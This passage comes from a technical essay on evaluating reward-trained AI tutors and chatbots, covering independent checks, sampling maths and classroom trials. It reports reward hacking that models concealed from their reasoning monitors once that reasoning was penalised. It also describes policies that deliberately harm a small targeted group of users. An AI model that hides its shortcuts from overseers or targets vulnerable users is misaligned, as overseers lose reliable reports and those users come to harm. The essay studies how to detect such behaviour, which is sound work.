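Δ = log p(reply without the rubric) − log p(reply with the rubric).

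Suppose the policy gives each token a probability of 0.50 with the rubric and 0.40 without it. Then Δ = −0.22. If the probability without the rubric later rises to 0.48, Δ rises to −0.04, and the policy now writes almost as it would with the rubric. In four training runs, Δ correlated with the reference models' scores at 0.91 to 0.97 and peaked within 100 steps of them. With a weak training judge, Δ stopped improving partway through training, while the judge's own score peaked at or near the end.

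This measure assumes the policy understands the rubric, and it can't detect anything the rubric leaves out. With the stronger training judge, Δ kept improving through the end of the medical run, but reference models that judged without the rubric preferred the untrained model.

For conversations, the designer also needs a second simulated user, preferably from another developer. LOGIGEN's agent did worse with an unfamiliar customer, which a second judge reading only the training conversations could easily have missed. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* lists five ways a simulated student can make a tutor look better than it is. The student may fake confusion, know things it shouldn't, leak its hidden profile into the conversation, share biases with the judge, or learn in ways that people don't. Two simulators built on similar models can share all of these faults, so agreement between them is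 only modestly reassuring.

Someone should also read the dialogues, starting with those that had the largest positive advantages, since training is about to make their messages more likely. Reading the best and worst lessons from the same group side by side helps show what one tutor did that the other didn't. The reader should also check the dialogues on which the training judge and the outside judge disagree most. Simple counts, such as the share of messages that open with the same word, can reveal habits that are invisible in a single reply.

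### When a check becomes part of the reward

If a developer subtracts points whenever a check detects a bad habit, the check is no longer independent. Mahmoud and colleagues kept their three reference models out of the reward and used them only to look for hacking, while *Judging the Judges* proposes training on a panel's scores. Both are reasonable uses of a panel, but a developer who trains on its scores needs another way to find out whether the policy has learned to exploit the panel.

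Dragan and Popa (2026) explain in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning, the working that precedes its answer. In one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally applied to that reasoning. Hacking-related language in the reasoning fell by 61 per cent, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

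Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), says that features of the model's solutions associated with reward hacking became 26 per cent more common during the run. If the number of shortcuts grew in the same proportion, every 100 at the start became 126 at the end. Unmentioned shortcuts rose from 11 to 46, and mentioned ones fell from 89 to 80. A developer who counted only hacking-related words would have thought that reward hacking had fallen by more than half.

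This run was small and not part of any released model. In a comparable run where grading no longer included the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is evidence that the penalty caused the fall in mentions in the first run. Deng and colleagues give the same risk as a reason to predict hacking in advance instead of adding a detector to the reward.

When a conversational reward penalises detected cheating, the penalty rate can fall during training either because the policy cheats less or because the check catches less of the cheating. If a policy cheats in a share h of dialogues and the check catches a share q of those, the penalty applies to a share h × q. Suppose h is 0.4 and q is 0.9, so the penalty applies to 36 per cent of dialogues, and training reduces this to 12 per cent. The policy may now cheat in about 13 per cent of dialogues, with the check still catching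 90 per cent of cases, or it may still cheat in 40 per cent, with the check catching only 30 per cent of cases. Distinguishing between these possibilities requires a check outside the reward.

Penalties are safest when the penalised text is itself the harm. If a counselling model stops opening its replies with "Okay", the fault is gone, which is why evolving penalties can work for habits of style. A written plan to mislead a customer is only evidence of harm, so a model can stop writing the plan and still deceive the customer. Penalties for answer leakage fall somewhere between these cases, because the leak is in the tutor's message but a judge has to recognise it.

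Instead of penalising cheating, a designer can sometimes remove the reason for it, as EDUARDO's masked test does for copied answers. Where a penalty is necessary, the developer should keep at least one check of the same behaviour out of the reward and be wary of using that check repeatedly to choose between versions. Picking the best of a hundred versions by a held-out score also optimises for that score, though more weakly than training on it does.

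### How many dialogues to read

After training, a developer might read a random sample of conversations to look for harm. This works poorly when the policy harms only a few people. Suppose it targets 2 per cent of users, as in the experiment with gameable users, and 90 per cent of its conversations with them are harmful. If everyone else gets good advice and all users talk to it equally often, only 0.02 × 0.9 = 1.8 per cent of all conversations are harmful.

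The chance that n random dialogues include no harmful one is 0.982ⁿ. For a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one, this has to fall to 0.05, so

n = log 0.05 / log 0.982 ≈ 165.

A sample of 165 dialogues contains three harmful ones on average, and a busy reader may dismiss one or two odd replies as accidents. If the reader recognises only half of the harmful dialogues, the sample has to double to catch as many. Testing the targeted users directly should require far fewer dialogues.

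| Dialogues sampled from | Recognisably harmful | Needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| All users, with a reader who misses half | 0.9% | 332 |
| All users | 1.8% | 165 |
| A group in which 20% are targeted | 18% | 16 |
| Targeted users only | 90% | 2 |

The third row matters most in practice, since a developer rarely knows exactly whom a policy targets. Sampling from a roughly guessed group, such as users who describe themselves as lonely or mention an addiction, reduces the work about tenfold if it raises the share of targeted users from 2 to 20 per cent. A wrong guess doesn't help. In the experiment where the policy targeted users who liked red, a tester who sampled by age or gullibility would have done no better than by sampling at random.

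The calculation also assumes that each dialogue comes from a different user. If 165 dialogues come from only 20 users, there is a 67 per cent chance that none of them belongs to the targeted group, and then all 165 dialogues will look fine. The tester should therefore sample users first, then their dialogues.

Finding no harmful dialogues in a test is also weak evidence that harm is rare. If all 165 dialogues in a sample are clean, the true harm rate could still be as high as 1.8 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. For a service with a million conversations a day, that rate would mean 18,000 harmful ones daily.

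With simulated users, a tester can check more efficiently by keeping the request the same, changing one fact in the user's profile or history, and comparing the replies. If the chatbot encourages a user who seems dependent on it to gamble but warns an otherwise identical user, two dialogues are enough to reveal a possible problem. Since a policy can also identify users without a profile, some tests should reveal the user's traits only gradually.

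### Testing with people, and testing later

Very few studies of language-model tutors have reached the last stage of checking. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?*, a survey from October 2026, covers 88 studies. Of these, 76 at least assessed the quality of the teaching, but only the ten already mentioned measured learning in people, and only one of those ten tested transfer or delayed retention. This doesn't mean the other studies failed, since many set out only to build a component such as a student simulator. But even among the 34 that reported an outcome for a learner or a task, fewer than a third measured learning in people.

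The choice of test can reverse a result. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment with nearly a thousand high-school mathematics students in Turkey. One group practised with GPT Base, an ordinary chat interface, and another with GPT Tutor, which used teachers' input to give hints instead of answers (Knowledge at Wharton, *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education*). Compared with a third group that had no AI, practice grades were 48 per cent higher with GPT Base and 127 per cent higher with GPT Tutor.

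The students then took an exam without help. Those who had practised with GPT Base scored 17 per cent lower than those who had practised without AI. GPT Tutor largely avoided this harm, but its students did not clearly do better than the group without AI. Bastani and colleagues didn't train either assistant on practice grades. If they had, the reward would have favoured both assistants over no AI by a wide margin, although neither group of students beat the group without AI on the exam.

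Delayed testing matters even when students practise properly. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) randomised more than 6,000 middle-school students in Tennessee to different versions of a mathematics program. Some versions required three correct answers in a row before students could move on. This rule raised the share who managed three in a row on the first exercise by 28.7 percentage points, but by itself it produced no clear gain on a test a week later. A designer could easily have used three correct answers in a row as an outcome reward, because they look like good evidence of mastery.

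The same experiment compared versions with and without an AI tutor that avoided giving direct answers. The tutor slowed students down but made their next attempt after a mistake more likely to be correct. Under the three-in-a-row rule, students with the tutor scored about three points higher a week later than those without it on the first topic they had practised, but about the same on the matching question from the topic they had not practised. The gain was marginally significant, but the unpractised topic is a useful control because a group that was simply better at mathematics should have done better on both.

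Real students may also hardly use a tutor. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) followed students with access to Khanmigo, Khan Academy's AI tutor, for two years. Ninety-six per cent tried it, but the median student wrote to it in only 17 per cent of the exercise sessions in which they had made a mistake, and most messages were bare answers or clicks on suggested prompts. Learning gains were similar to those from the same exercises without AI. The simulated students in the ETH and EDUARDO experiments replied to every message, so neither reward measured whether a tutor could get a student to start talking.

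*Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the five-month trial in which reinforcement learning chose practice problems for students taking a Python course at ten high schools in Taipei. To set the difficulty of the next problem, the algorithm estimated each student's mastery partly from the number of serious attempts and the quality of the chat, both judged by a language model.

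Students took the final exam in person, without devices, and external graders marked it. Among the 770 students in the analysis, those with the adaptive sequence scored 0.15 standard deviations higher than those with a fixed one. Chung and colleagues equate this with six to nine months of schooling by some estimates, though Chung told The Hechinger Report that the conversion was "not a perfect estimate". The exam was independent of the language model's judgments, so neither a student nor an algorithm could have raised the score just by producing impressive chats. However, the result concerns the choice of problems, so it is not direct evidence about rewards for tutoring messages.

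The average gain may also combine different effects for different students. Beginners gained 0.215 standard deviations, while students who already knew some Python gained 0.008. The reported p-values imply a standard error of about 0.14 for the difference between these gains, so the true difference could be much smaller. If the difference is real, a school whose students already know some Python would have little reason to adopt the system.

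Developers should choose subgroups before they see the results. Twenty independent comparisons at the usual 5 per cent threshold have a 64 per cent chance of producing at least one false alarm. For a tutor, prior knowledge is an obvious choice, because a hint that helps one student may confuse another. For a companion or a shopping assistant, the groups should include the people least able to recognise bad advice.

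None of these trials compared a tutor before and after training on a conversational reward. A direct test would randomly assign students to the trained tutor, the untrained model or practice without a tutor, then give everyone new problems a week or more later, without help. Comparing the trained tutor with the untrained model would measure the effect of the reward, and comparing it with practice alone would show whether the tutor was worth having. To detect a difference of d standard deviations between two groups with 80 per cent probability, each group needs about

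n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

students. For an effect as large as the one in Taipei, that is roughly 700 in each group, or 2,100 in all. A smaller trial that found no difference would leave open whether the reward had failed or the trial had missed its effect.
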